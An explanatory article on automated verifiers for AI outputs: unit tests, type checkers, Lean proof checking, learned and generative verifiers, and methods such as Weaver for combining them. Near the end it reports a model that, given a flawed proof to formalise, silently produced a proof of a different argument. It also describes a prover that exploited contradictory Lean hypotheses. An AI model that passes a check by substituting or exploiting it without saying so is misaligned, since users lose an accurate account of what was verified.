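# Using strong verifiers to improve AI outputs: feedback to users and selection at inference time

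## What a verifier does and why it can improve a generator

A verifier is an automated procedure that judges whether a generator's output is correct. The generator is usually a large language model or an agent built on one, and its outputs for the same task are called candidates. Test suites for code, proof checkers for mathematics, and language models prompted to grade answers are all verifiers. A verifier can improve what people get from a generator without retraining the generator, either by showing a user what is wrong with an output or by selecting one of several candidates at inference time.

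Suppose a programmer asks a generator for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers without changing the list. The generator writes five functions, and a check runs each of them on two lists: 3, 1, 2 (median 2) and 4, 1, 3, 2 (median 2.5). The first function takes the middle element without sorting and returns 1 for the first list. The second sorts, but it picks the upper of the two middle numbers and returns 3 for the second list. The third averages the two middle numbers but rounds the result down to 2. The fourth and fifth pass. A programming tool can show the programmer the three failures, each with the input that triggers it, or it can discard them and return one of the two that passed. The fifth function is still wrong, because it sorts the caller's list in place and neither test checks whether the list has changed.

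Early work on this kind of selection in language models used school arithmetic. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps to solve and that the GPT-3 models of the time often failed. They fine-tuned one model as the generator, sampled 100 solutions from it for every training problem, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest, a procedure now called best-of-N. A generator and verifier with 6 billion parameters each slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion, so adding the verifier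 improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. The verifier did not help when there were only a few training problems.

Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and that their training labels counted those as correct. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, call a check on the final answer "outcome verification" and a check on each reasoning step "process verification". Grade-school problems have long been easy for frontier models, but the 2021 design of sampling candidates, scoring them and returning the top one is still in use.

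### Why checking can be easier than producing

One reason Cobbe and colleagues gave for their result is that verification is generally simpler than generation. In the median example, a correct function has to handle every list, but a single wrong result is enough to reject a function. This advantage applies only to rejection. Passing any number of tests doesn't prove that a function is right for every list, which is why the fifth function was accepted.

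The size of the advantage depends on the task. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives Sudoku as an example of a task that takes long to solve but is trivial to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei also observes that preparation can make checking easier. Reading someone else's code for errors is tedious, but once somebody has written test cases with ample coverage, each candidate takes moments to check. Writing the tests takes effort before the first candidate is checked, but the same tests can be reused for all the later ones.

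Measurements on language models show a similar split. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, using language models as the verifiers. Verification raised accuracy most on Sudoku, on logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a formula, and on school and competition mathematics. It helped less on tests of general and scientific knowledge, where a model needs essentially the same knowledge to check an answer as to give it. The figures will have changed since, because larger models know more, but that reason for the split does not depend on model size.

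A common objection is that verification seems easier than generation partly because of which problems people look at. The post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a counterexample from computability theory: anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Several replies argue that a checker need not decide every case, because it can reject any program that does not obviously halt or require a proof that it halts. This answer works well for selection if the generator produces some correct candidates that are also easy to judge. It is weaker when something pushes the generator towards outputs that merely look right, and the post's defence relies largely on such adversarial cases.

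It is very hard to establish that a program has no security holes, but usually quick to confirm one that someone has pointed out. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a language model that flags possible bugs in a large code base. A person can judge a flagged bug far more easily than find it. A verifier can therefore be useful to a person even when nobody would rely on it to catch every problem.

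### The generation-verification gap

Selection can only help if at least one candidate is good. The usual measure is pass@K, the share of tasks for which at least one of K candidates is correct. The median task counts as a success for pass@5 because the fourth function is correct, but picking at random between the two survivors returns that function only half the time. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines the generation-verification gap as pass@K minus the share of tasks on which the selected candidate is correct, so a verifier that never erred would reduce the gap to zero.

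*The Future of Facts* (2026) describes several other phenomena that go by the same name. In each, models verify outputs better than they produce them, as when a model recognises a fact that it fails to recall. This is nearly the reverse of the selection problem, in which the generator has produced the right answer but the system fails to pick it out. Only the definition by subtraction applies here.

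*Weaver* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, 2025) shows how wide the gap between majority voting and perfect selection can be. The team had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, answer each question in GPQA Diamond 100 times. GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions with four options each. The first answer was right on 42.9% of the questions, and the most frequent answer was right on only 45.5%. At least one of the 100 answers was right on 82.8% of the questions (pass@100), so perfect selection would beat majority voting by 37.3 points. The team's 2026 paper gives slightly different figures for the same model, 47.4% for majority voting and 81.0% for pass@100.

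Lucky guesses account for part of that ceiling. Someone guessing at random among four options would almost certainly hit the right one within 100 tries, so pass@100 on a multiple-choice test partly measures how widely the answers vary. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had a pass@100 of 95.2%, well above the 70B model's, although its majority vote was right on only 30.7% of questions, not far from the 25% expected from guessing. Lucky hits should be rarer on MATH500, a set of competition problems without answer options. The 70B model scored 82.3% there by majority vote and 98.6% for pass@100, and this 16.3-point gap is probably a fairer estimate of how much selection could add. Better selection can still close part of the GPQA gap, since the Weaver system, which combines the judgements of many weak verifiers, reached 72.1% with the same generator.

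### How far to trust an accepted output

Whether a verifier closes the gap depends on two rates. The true acceptance rate, t, is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and the false acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. For the median function, t was 1 because the one correct function passed, and f was 1/4 because one of the four wrong functions passed. An exact checker, such as a proof checker, never accepts an output that violates the formal condition it was given, so f is 0 for that condition. A learned verifier, a model trained or prompted to judge outputs, rejects some correct candidates and accepts some wrong ones.

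What a user of the system wants to know is neither t nor f but accepted accuracy, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. It also depends on a, the generator's own accuracy. Out of all candidates, a share a·t is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − a)·f is wrong and accepted, so

accepted accuracy = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

Suppose that a verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1), and that the generator is right 30% of the time. Of 1,000 candidates, the verifier accepts 270 of the 300 correct ones and 70 of the 700 wrong ones, so accepted accuracy is 270/340, or 79%. If the generator is right only 5% of the time, the same verifier accepts 45 of the 50 correct candidates and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, and accepted accuracy drops to 45/140, or 32%. That is still more than six times the generator's own accuracy, but about two-thirds of the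 accepted outputs are wrong.

Acceptance by the verifier multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by t/f, which here is nine. A generator that is right one time in ten starts at odds of one to nine, so this verifier brings its accepted outputs to even odds. If the generator is less accurate than that, most accepted outputs are wrong. With weak generators, the accuracy of accepted outputs depends almost entirely on f. To reach 79% with the 5% generator, the verifier would have to cut f from 0.1 to about 0.012 while keeping t at 0.9.

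Learned verifiers can be very bad on this rate. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label 1,860 steps of olympiad-level solutions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked 29 verifiers to judge the same steps. The weaker verifiers marked almost every step as correct. The published scores for GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, work out to accepting about 98% of correct steps (t = 0.98) and about 86% of wrong ones (f = 0.86). Its approval therefore raised the chance that a step was correct only from 58%, the share of all steps that were correct, to about 61%. GPT-5 was a much better verifier. Its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong steps averaged 87%.

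The formula treats t and f as fixed properties of the verifier, but they also depend on the generator and the problem. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had fifteen models, most of them from 2024, judge one another's answers on twelve benchmarks. As generators became stronger, verifiers caught clearly fewer of their errors, so f rose along with a. On harder problems t fell, while f followed no clear trend. The 32% in the example may therefore be too optimistic if the generator's accuracy is low because the problems are hard, and too pessimistic if it is low because the generator is weak and makes crude mistakes. Averages also hide differences between tasks. On a task where the generator never finds the right answer, a is 0 and every candidate the verifier accepts is wrong, whatever its t and f on other tasks.

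### Why selection and feedback punish different errors

The word "positive" has opposite meanings in different work on verifiers. In work on selection, a positive is an accepted output, so Lu and colleagues call t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. In a tool that reports bugs, a positive is a reported problem, so a false positive is a report of a bug in correct code. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, from a project that maintains test problems for automated theorem provers, also defines its terms by the faults a verifier finds. A complete verifier finds every fault, so f is 0, and a sound one finds only faults, so t is 1. The terms "true acceptance rate" and "false acceptance rate" have the same meaning in both settings.

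In selection, false acceptance does the most harm. A wrong candidate that the verifier accepts goes to the user as the answer, while rejecting a correct one does little harm if the generator can supply another. In the earlier example, the generator is right 30% of the time. If the system draws candidates until the verifier accepts one, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, it needs about three draws on average. If a stricter threshold halves t to 0.45 and lowers f to 0.01, accepted accuracy rises from 79% to 95%, but the average rises to about seven draws. For many tasks the added accuracy is worth the extra draws, although drawing more candidates also creates more chances for an imperfect verifier to accept a wrong one.

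When a verifier is used for feedback, a person has to read each report, so a stricter verifier can be less useful. Suppose that a competent generator writes 1,000 functions, 950 of them correct, and that the verifier reports one problem for each function it rejects. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, it accepts 855 correct functions and 5 wrong ones, so accepted accuracy is above 99%. But it also reports 140 problems, of which only 45 are real. The stricter setting that worked well for selection would produce about 570 reports, fewer than one in ten of them real, and most programmers would switch such a tool off.

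A user can check a verifier's finding and dismiss it if it is wrong, but a selection system cannot dismiss a wrong answer it has already accepted. For the user to check a finding, it has to name the faulty line or an input that breaks the code. A score alone is enough to rank candidates, but it gives a programmer nothing to check. If the verifier misses a problem, the user is no worse off than without the tool, unless they take the absence of findings as a sign that the code is correct.

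## Choosing a check that can be run exactly

Compilers, test runners and proof checkers apply a fixed rule to a candidate. They normally return the same result every time, and they can usually show which line or input caused a rejection. The difficulty is that the rule may not match what the user wants.

The two tests for the median function were right but incomplete, since they didn't check for changes to the caller's list. Suppose instead that the person who wrote them had thought the median of 4, 1, 3, 2 was 3. The tests would then have accepted the function that picks the upper of the two middle numbers and rejected both functions that compute the median properly. Adding more tests can fix incompleteness, but it can't correct a wrong idea of the median, because the same person would repeat the mistake in each new test.

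### Checks that do not run the candidate

The fastest checks test only the form of an output. A program needs only milliseconds to count the words in a reply or confirm that a data file has the required fields. A message such as "212 words, limit 200" shows the user exactly what to change. Passing such a check establishes only that the output meets the constraint, and a reply within the 200-word limit can still be entirely false. For a few tasks, though, meeting the constraints is all that is required. A completed Sudoku grid that obeys the rules and keeps the given digits is a solution. A school timetable comes close, but someone has to write down every constraint, including easily forgotten ones such as the time teachers need to walk between buildings.

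A type checker reads a program without running it and works out what kind of value each expression can have. If the programmer declares the input of the median function as a `Sequence`, a Python type that allows reading but has no operation for sorting in place, the type checker will flag the line where the fifth function sorts the caller's list. This check covers every possible list, which no number of tests could do. The other wrong functions pass because each returns a number, as declared.

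Static analysers use the same approach to look for suspicious patterns, such as a file that the program never closes or user input that reaches a database query unfiltered. No algorithm can settle such questions for every program, so each analyser must miss some faults or raise some false alarms. Some report every fault they can't rule out, and the user has to sort through the false alarms. Others report only very likely faults, so a clean result from them is weak evidence that the code is correct. An analysis takes seconds for a small program and perhaps minutes for a large code base, and each report names a line and the rule it breaks.

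### Unit tests

A unit test runs the candidate on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Passing the tests shows that the code behaved as expected on those inputs, on that machine. It doesn't show how the code behaves on other inputs, or whether it has side effects that the tests don't check. Test suites with few cases accept many wrong programs, and even published benchmarks contain tests that reject correct code.

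Running a test on a single function takes almost no time or compute. A large software project needs an environment with the right version of every library, and generated code should run in a sandbox in case it does damage. Most of the work is in setting this up and writing the tests. A failed test gives the user perhaps the most useful message of any check, such as "for 4, 1, 3, 2 the function returned 3, expected 2.5", and anyone can reproduce the failure in a minute.

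To cover more inputs without working out expected values by hand, a programmer can generate thousands of random lists and check a general property of each result, for example that at least half of the numbers are no larger than the result and at least half are no smaller. Many textbooks define a median this way. But the upper of the two middle numbers also has this property, so the second function would pass on every list. The random test leaves few gaps in coverage, but the property it checks is weaker than what the programmer meant. Comparing the result with that of a slow, obviously correct implementation would catch the mistake.

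### Comparison with a reference answer

When a reference answer is already known, a program can compare the candidate's final answer with it, as Cobbe and colleagues did to label their training solutions. A user's new question has no reference answer, so the method can't select answers to it and is useful mainly for exercises and for labelling candidates used to test other verifiers. A match shows that the two answers agree, but the reasoning may still be faulty and the reference answer may be wrong. The feedback is the expected answer, which the designers of a teaching tool may prefer to hide.

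A plain text comparison rejects correct answers that are written differently from the reference. One of the mechanics problems in *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the reference answer y = (2/3)x − 20/3. A candidate that ends with 2x − 3y = 20 would fail, even though it describes the same line. Algebra software can settle many such cases by simplifying the difference between two expressions, but it can't match "NaCl" with "sodium chloride".

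The usual remedy is to replace the exact check with a language model that compares the answers. Li and colleagues measured the errors this introduces on 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. QwQ-32B, an open model from early 2025, answered every question, and experts judged 45% of the answers correct. Li and colleagues then compared xVerify, a family of small models trained to compare answers, with general Qwen2.5 models that were only prompted to do so. Each verifier read the full response and the reference answer.

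The specialised models were stricter. The team reported two scores for each verifier, which its discussion implies are accuracy and recall. If so, the most accurate xVerify model accepted 85% of correct answers and about 4% of wrong ones, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model accepted 94% and about 25%. An answer's odds of being correct therefore rose about 21-fold when the specialised model accepted it, but only about fourfold when the general one did. In mathematics, however, the specialised model accepted just 54% of correct answers, compared with 92% for the general model.

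These verifiers had to reply within eight tokens, too few to work through an algebraic equivalence, and several reasoning models produced no valid verdict. A current general model allowed to reason before answering would probably do much better, so the figures are a poor guide to which kind of model to choose today. It still makes sense to run the exact comparison first and send only the mismatches to a model, so that its errors can't affect answers that already match.

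### Proof checkers and faithful statements

A formal proof can cover every input at once. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, an author writes a statement in precise notation and then proves it. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the hypotheses or earlier results. Users don't have to trust the proof's author, so a language model can submit thousands of bad attempts without harm. The user should confirm only that the proof adds no axioms and doesn't contain `sorry`, the keyword that stands in for a missing proof.

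Lean checks most proofs in seconds or minutes, although large projects take longer. Writing a formal proof takes much more work than checking one, but models have greatly reduced that work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports OpenAI's figures of about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. When Lean rejects a proof, it shows the step that failed and what remained to be proved there. This helps someone who reads Lean, but a rejection doesn't mean that the theorem is false.

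Acceptance establishes the formal statement exactly as written. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems*, a report on an early theorem prover for Lean, contains a statement that differs from the exercise behind it. With the hypotheses renamed, it reads:

```lean
theorem sum_is_zero (a b : ℝ) (f g : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hf : ∀ x, f x = a * x + b)
    (hg : ∀ x, f x = b * x + a)
    (hab : a ≠ b)
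    (h : ∀ x, f (g x) - g (f x) = b - a) :
    a + b = 0
```

The exercise evidently concerns two functions, f(x) = ax + b and g(x) = bx + a, where a ≠ b. The student has to show that if f(g(x)) − g(f(x)) = b − a for every x, then a + b = 0. This is true because the difference equals a² − b² + b − a, so a² = b², and since a ≠ b, a = −b.

In the Lean version, the line that should define g defines f a second time. Setting x to 0 gives f(0) = b from one line and f(0) = a from the next, so a = b, which contradicts the hypothesis that they differ. Anything follows from contradictory hypotheses, so Lean would also accept a proof that a + b = 17. OpenAI's prover found a proof that sets x to 0. It is valid but does not establish the theorem in the exercise.

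One way to catch this fault is to look for an example that satisfies all the hypotheses. For the exercise, a = 1 and b = −1 satisfy them, but no example satisfies those of the Lean statement. This test finds only contradictions. A statement can be consistent and still too weak, like the property that the upper middle number satisfies, so a person who knows what the theorem should be has to read it. In research mathematics, that person also has to read the definitions it depends on.

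### Checked and unchecked results in OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one might contain errors.

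OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean would have rejected a formal proof containing that step. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, Mint reports. Infobae quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He worries about the majority that have not been formalised, because he thinks some of those proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

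Someone who wants to rely on a formalised result has to read only its statement and definitions. For an unformalised result, an expert has to follow the entire argument, and there are hundreds of unformalised results. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). It also quotes Alex Townsend of Cornell University, who thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. OpenAI had been more selective in August, when it released ten results, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Requiring a Lean proof in October would have held back more than half of that release's main results, and if Sutherland is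 right, most of those are correct or fixable. Lean's true acceptance rate therefore depends on how many correct results have been formalised.

Even a formalised result may come with a faulty written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, an incorrect proof to translate into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and the proof relied on the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A student who took Lean's acceptance as approval of their own argument would miss the mistake.

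Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. A lemma in the paper bounds a certain number of derivatives of one function using four more derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs five more. The paper's version is stronger, and the Lean code doesn't establish it. The lemma may still be true, and the team doesn't claim that the written proof is right or wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

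The team also argues that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem. This is a worst-case result and does not measure how often translations go wrong in practice. The examples are reason enough for a tool that reports results to users to label only the theorem as formally proved, not the accompanying text.

### Checks that a language model writes

Most users will write neither a Lean statement nor a test suite, but a language model can write checks for them. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, start from a set of outputs with correct or wrong labels and search for a few short Python functions that together predict the labels. The procedure runs as follows:

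1. A language model reads the task description and labelled examples and proposes up to three sets of functions. Each function returns true or false, and by default a set accepts an output only if all its functions return true.
2. The program scores each set on the labelled outputs and picks the most promising one to revise.
3. A second prompt asks the model to act as a critic. It receives examples that the set wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected and describes the loopholes and the rules that are too strict.
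4. A third prompt asks for up to three revised sets, which join the pool. After 20 rounds, the program returns the set that predicts the labels best and prefers the smaller one in a near tie.

The score that decides which set to revise next is

score = F1 + α·√(log(1 + T)/(1 + v)) − β·m + γ·s

F1 measures how well the set predicts the labels. T is the number of revisions so far and v is the number that started from this set, so the second term favours sets that have been revised less often. m is the number of functions, and s is 1 if the set correctly classifies more than half of the correct outputs and more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. The weights α, β and γ differ by task.

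When GPT-5.4 wrote the checks for GPT-4.1's answers to AIME, a mathematics competition for schools, the search raised F1 from 38.8 to 80.1. The starting score was very low. If F1 is averaged over correct and wrong outputs, which is consistent with the published numbers, a check that rejects every answer would also score 38.8. The final score is probably somewhat optimistic, because the search selected checks by their performance on these same labelled answers. When applied to another model's answers to the same questions, the AIME checks still scored 74.8, but the GPT-5.4 checks for a benchmark of multi-step function calls fell from 85.1 to 49.7.

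Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then gave the best checks to GPT-4.1 as tools and told it to try at least one on a draft before answering. Accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, and from 36.7% to 43.3% on AIME. It rose from 39.0% to 42.9% on programming problems and from 61.7% to 63.3% on function calls. The AIME gain amounts to four problems if the figures cover all 60 from 2024 and 2025. The baseline was GPT-4.1 without tools, so part of the improvement may come from rereading the draft. IFBench probably gained most because a program can often check directly whether a reply follows an instruction, and the model can then fix the reply.

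These functions are deterministic, but they don't check correctness exactly. A language model first extracts the fields they need, such as the final answer, and it can extract them wrongly. The rules also forbid the functions from executing code, so they can inspect a candidate program but can't test it. Most of the checks the search produced test an answer's format or internal consistency, and a wrong answer can pass both kinds. Still, each function has a name and a description that a tool can show the user when the check fails.

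### Choosing among the checks

The choice of check often depends on whether the user already has a written rule, runnable code, a known answer or a formal statement. When several checks apply, it is more efficient to start with those that need the least compute and run the more demanding ones only on the candidates that pass.

| Check | Choose it when | Acceptance establishes | It leaves open | Cost | Message to the user |
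|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format or constraint check | The requirement is a rule a program can test | The output obeys the rule | Whether the content is right, unless the rules are the whole task | Milliseconds | The broken rule and where |
| Type checker or static analysis | The output is code | No fault of the kinds the tool can detect | What the code computes, and faults the tool misses | Seconds to minutes | A line and the rule it breaks |
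| Unit tests | The code can run and someone knows what it should do | Expected behaviour on the tested inputs | Other inputs and unobserved side effects | Cheap to run, but tests and environment take work | An input with the expected and actual results |
| Reference answer | Someone already knows the answer | The final answers agree | The reasoning, and errors in the reference | Almost nothing, or one model call for equivalent forms | The expected answer |
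| Proof checker | The claim has a formal statement that someone has read | The statement holds in every case it covers | Whether it is the intended claim, and whether the written argument is sound | Usually minutes to check, often hours to write | The failed step and what remains to be proved |
| Checks written by a model | Labelled outputs exist but no exact rule does | The output resembles the correct examples in the checked respects | Correctness itself | A search beforehand, then a model call per output | The name and description of the failed check |

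## Building a verifier when no exact check exists

No compiler or proof checker can verify a proof in ordinary prose, an answer to a new chemistry question, or a change to software that has no tests. The usual substitute is a learned verifier, which can score the whole answer, score every step, or write out its own check before giving a verdict. Training a verifier to make more detailed judgements requires more detailed data.

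### Scoring whole answers

An outcome verifier reads a problem and a candidate and returns one number. Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 verifier for school arithmetic was of this kind. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model and train it to give a score r, between 0 and 1, by minimising

loss = −(average of log r over correct candidates) − (average of log(1 − r) over wrong candidates)

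A correct candidate adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model scores it 0.9 and about 2.3 if the model scores it 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

Developers train the verifier on candidate outputs labelled correct or wrong. In mathematics, these labels are easy to produce if the final answers are known. Developers also need many wrong candidates, which a strong generator rarely produces on easy problems.

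Many developers train verifiers on equal numbers of correct and wrong candidates, which makes the scores too high when the generator is usually wrong. Suppose the verifier gives a candidate 0.8, or odds of four to one. If the generator is right only one time in ten, the starting odds are one to nine rather than even, so the candidate's odds are four to nine, a probability of about 31%. Correcting for this doesn't change the order of the candidates, so the original score still works for selection, but a user who saw "80%" would be badly misled.

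### Scoring each step

A step verifier scores each step of a solution, so it can show where the reasoning goes wrong. Its training data need a label for every step, which experts can supply only slowly. Mathematicians labeled 1,860 steps for Hard2Verify just to make a test set, and training usually requires many more.

A cheaper method is to have the generator finish the solution several times from a given step and count how often it reaches the known answer. If six of eight continuations from step three succeed, step three gets the label 0.75. This needs only final answers and computing time, but the label also depends on the generator's ability. A weak generator may fail from a good step, which gives that step a low label, while a strong one may correct an earlier error, which gives the bad step a high label.

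To rank candidate solutions, the system must combine each solution's step scores into one number. Multiplying the scores penalises long solutions. If every step scores 0.95, a three-step solution gets 0.86 and a ten-step solution gets 0.60. Using the lowest step score avoids this, but a single misjudged step can then give a correct solution a low score.

### Writing out the check

A generative verifier gives its verdict as text. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, fine-tuned small language models to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" after reading a problem and a candidate answer. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as the next token. This simple version needs the same labels as an outcome verifier and performed about as well or slightly better.

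The larger improvement came from letting the model reason first. It writes a check of the solution step by step and only then answers "Yes" or "No". Two checks of the same candidate can differ, so the team sampled K of them, usually 32, and averaged:

score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) / K

where pᵢ is the probability of "Yes" after the i-th check.

In one test problem, two streaming services "normally cost $10 a month each" but come with a 20% discount as a bundle. The candidate solution didn't account for "each" and priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16. An outcome verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the bundle's price itself and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

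Training such a verifier takes written checks as well as labels. The team had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model from 2023, write the checks and kept those whose verdict matched the known label. This filter is weak because a guess matches the label half the time, so the team also showed Gemini a reference solution with the right final answer while it wrote the checks. Selecting solutions with a 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on these checks solved 91.7% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 87.8% when Gemini wrote the checks without one. The verifier never saw a reference solution. Training it to write correct solutions as well as checks also improved its verdicts, unless these solutions made up too much of the training data.

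In the final version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that using a generative verifier to select from 16 candidates raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. With 32 candidates, accuracy on two word puzzles rose from 5% to 45.3%. On MATH500 it rose from 28% to 44.6%, although the verifier had trained only on grade-school problems. These gains are over a single answer and come partly from drawing more candidates, so an outcome verifier is a fairer comparison. On MATH500 the generative verifier needed only about five candidates to match what the outcome verifier achieved with 32. The advantage was much smaller on GSM8K, where the outcome verifier needed about 1.2 times as many candidates.

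These generators are now far behind today's best models. The study's finding that small trained verifiers beat a larger model prompted to judge is also outdated. Models that reason at length before answering have since become good judges without special training, as GPT-5's results on Hard2Verify suggest.

A verifier can reach the correct verdict even when its written check is wrong. In an example from the 2024 version, John is 28, and twenty years ago he was twice as old as Jim. The candidate solution set up the wrong equation and concluded that Jim is now 44. The verifier marked that equation as correct, but at the last step it solved the problem again, got 24, and correctly rejected the answer. A student who read the check would have looked for the mistake in the wrong place.

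Averaging many checks removes errors that occur in only some of them. If the model misinterprets the problem in all 32 checks, averaging won't remove the error. Adding different verifiers can help, provided they don't misinterpret the problem too.

### Why independent errors cancel

Suppose three verifiers each accept 80% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones, and a generator is right one time in ten. One acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by 0.8/0.2, or four. If the verifiers err independently, three acceptances multiply the odds by 64, from 1:9 to 64:9, which is a probability of 88%. If all three always err on the same candidates, the second and third acceptances add nothing, so the odds are 4:9 and the probability is 31%, but a calculation that assumed independence would still give 88%.

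Real verifiers fall between these extremes, and they also differ in quality. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 open models with up to 72 billion parameters as verifiers, some trained to score answers and others prompted to judge them. On a single benchmark, selecting answers with the best verifier was as much as 37.5 points more accurate than selecting with the worst, yet a plain average gives every verifier the same weight.

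Bayes' rule gives the right weights when the verifiers' errors are independent. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by t/f, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f). Suppose verifier A has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, B has 0.8 and 0.2, and C has 0.7 and 0.3. If A accepts a candidate while B and C reject it, the odds change by a factor of 9 × 1/4 × 3/7, or about 0.96. The candidate's chances are almost unchanged, even though a majority vote would reject it.

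With enough labelled candidates, you can measure t and f directly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that weights fitted to all the labels beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. When they fitted the weights to only 1% of the labels, accuracy dropped by about 20%.

### How Weaver estimates accuracy from agreement

Weaver, built by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, avoids this problem by using the labels to estimate something simpler, the share a of candidates that are correct. The labels cover the answers to about 1% of the questions, often five to ten. Weaver then estimates each verifier's t and f mostly from how often the verifiers agree.

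If verifiers i and j err independently, they both accept a candidate with probability

a·tᵢ·tⱼ + (1 − a)·fᵢ·fⱼ

Subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance, the product of their overall acceptance rates, leaves

excess agreement = a(1 − a)·(tᵢ − fᵢ)·(tⱼ − fⱼ)

Two good verifiers agree more often than chance because both respond to whether the candidate is correct. Each pair's rate of agreement gives one equation, so three verifiers give three equations for the three unknown differences.

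Take A, B and C from above and 1,000 candidates, half of them correct. Each verifier accepts 500, so chance alone would make each pair accept 250 of the same candidates. In fact A and B both accept 370, A and C 330, and B and C 310. The excess agreements are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06, so for A

(t − f)² = (0.12 × 0.08) / (0.25 × 0.06) = 0.64

and t − f = 0.8. Since A accepts half of all candidates, t must be 0.9 and f must be 0.1. No candidate needed a label for this step. The square root could also be −0.8, which would mean that all three verifiers are worse than chance, so the method has to assume that most of them are better.

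Weaver does the same for all 33 verifiers at once and searches for the values that best fit all the pairs. Before that, it turns scores into yes-or-no verdicts and drops verifiers that seem uninformative, such as one that accepts 99% of candidates when only half are correct.

Shared errors distort the calculation. Suppose that B and C make some of the same mistakes, so the number of candidates they both accept rises from 310 to 350, while their individual error rates stay the same. The equations then give t as about 0.81 for A and 0.89 for B, which ranks B above A even though A is the best verifier.

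Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported an average of 87.7% over four benchmarks when Weaver chose among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Majority voting got 72.2%, and a single answer from o3-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model from early 2025, got 86.7%. Adding verifiers beyond the best one improved results by up to 8.5 points, but later additions helped less. The team attributes this to biases the verifiers share on hard questions.

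Running all the verifiers takes a lot of computing power, so the team trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's scores. This model kept more than 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%. The team trained it on 80% of each benchmark and tested it on the rest, so the result shows little about how it would do on other kinds of question.

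### FUSE: combining verifiers without labels

Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, remove the need for labels altogether. Their starting point is a 2015 method by Jaffe and colleagues that also looks at triples of verifiers. If three verifiers err independently, their three-way excess agreement is

a(1 − a)(1 − 2a)·(tᵢ − fᵢ)·(tⱼ − fⱼ)·(tₖ − fₖ)

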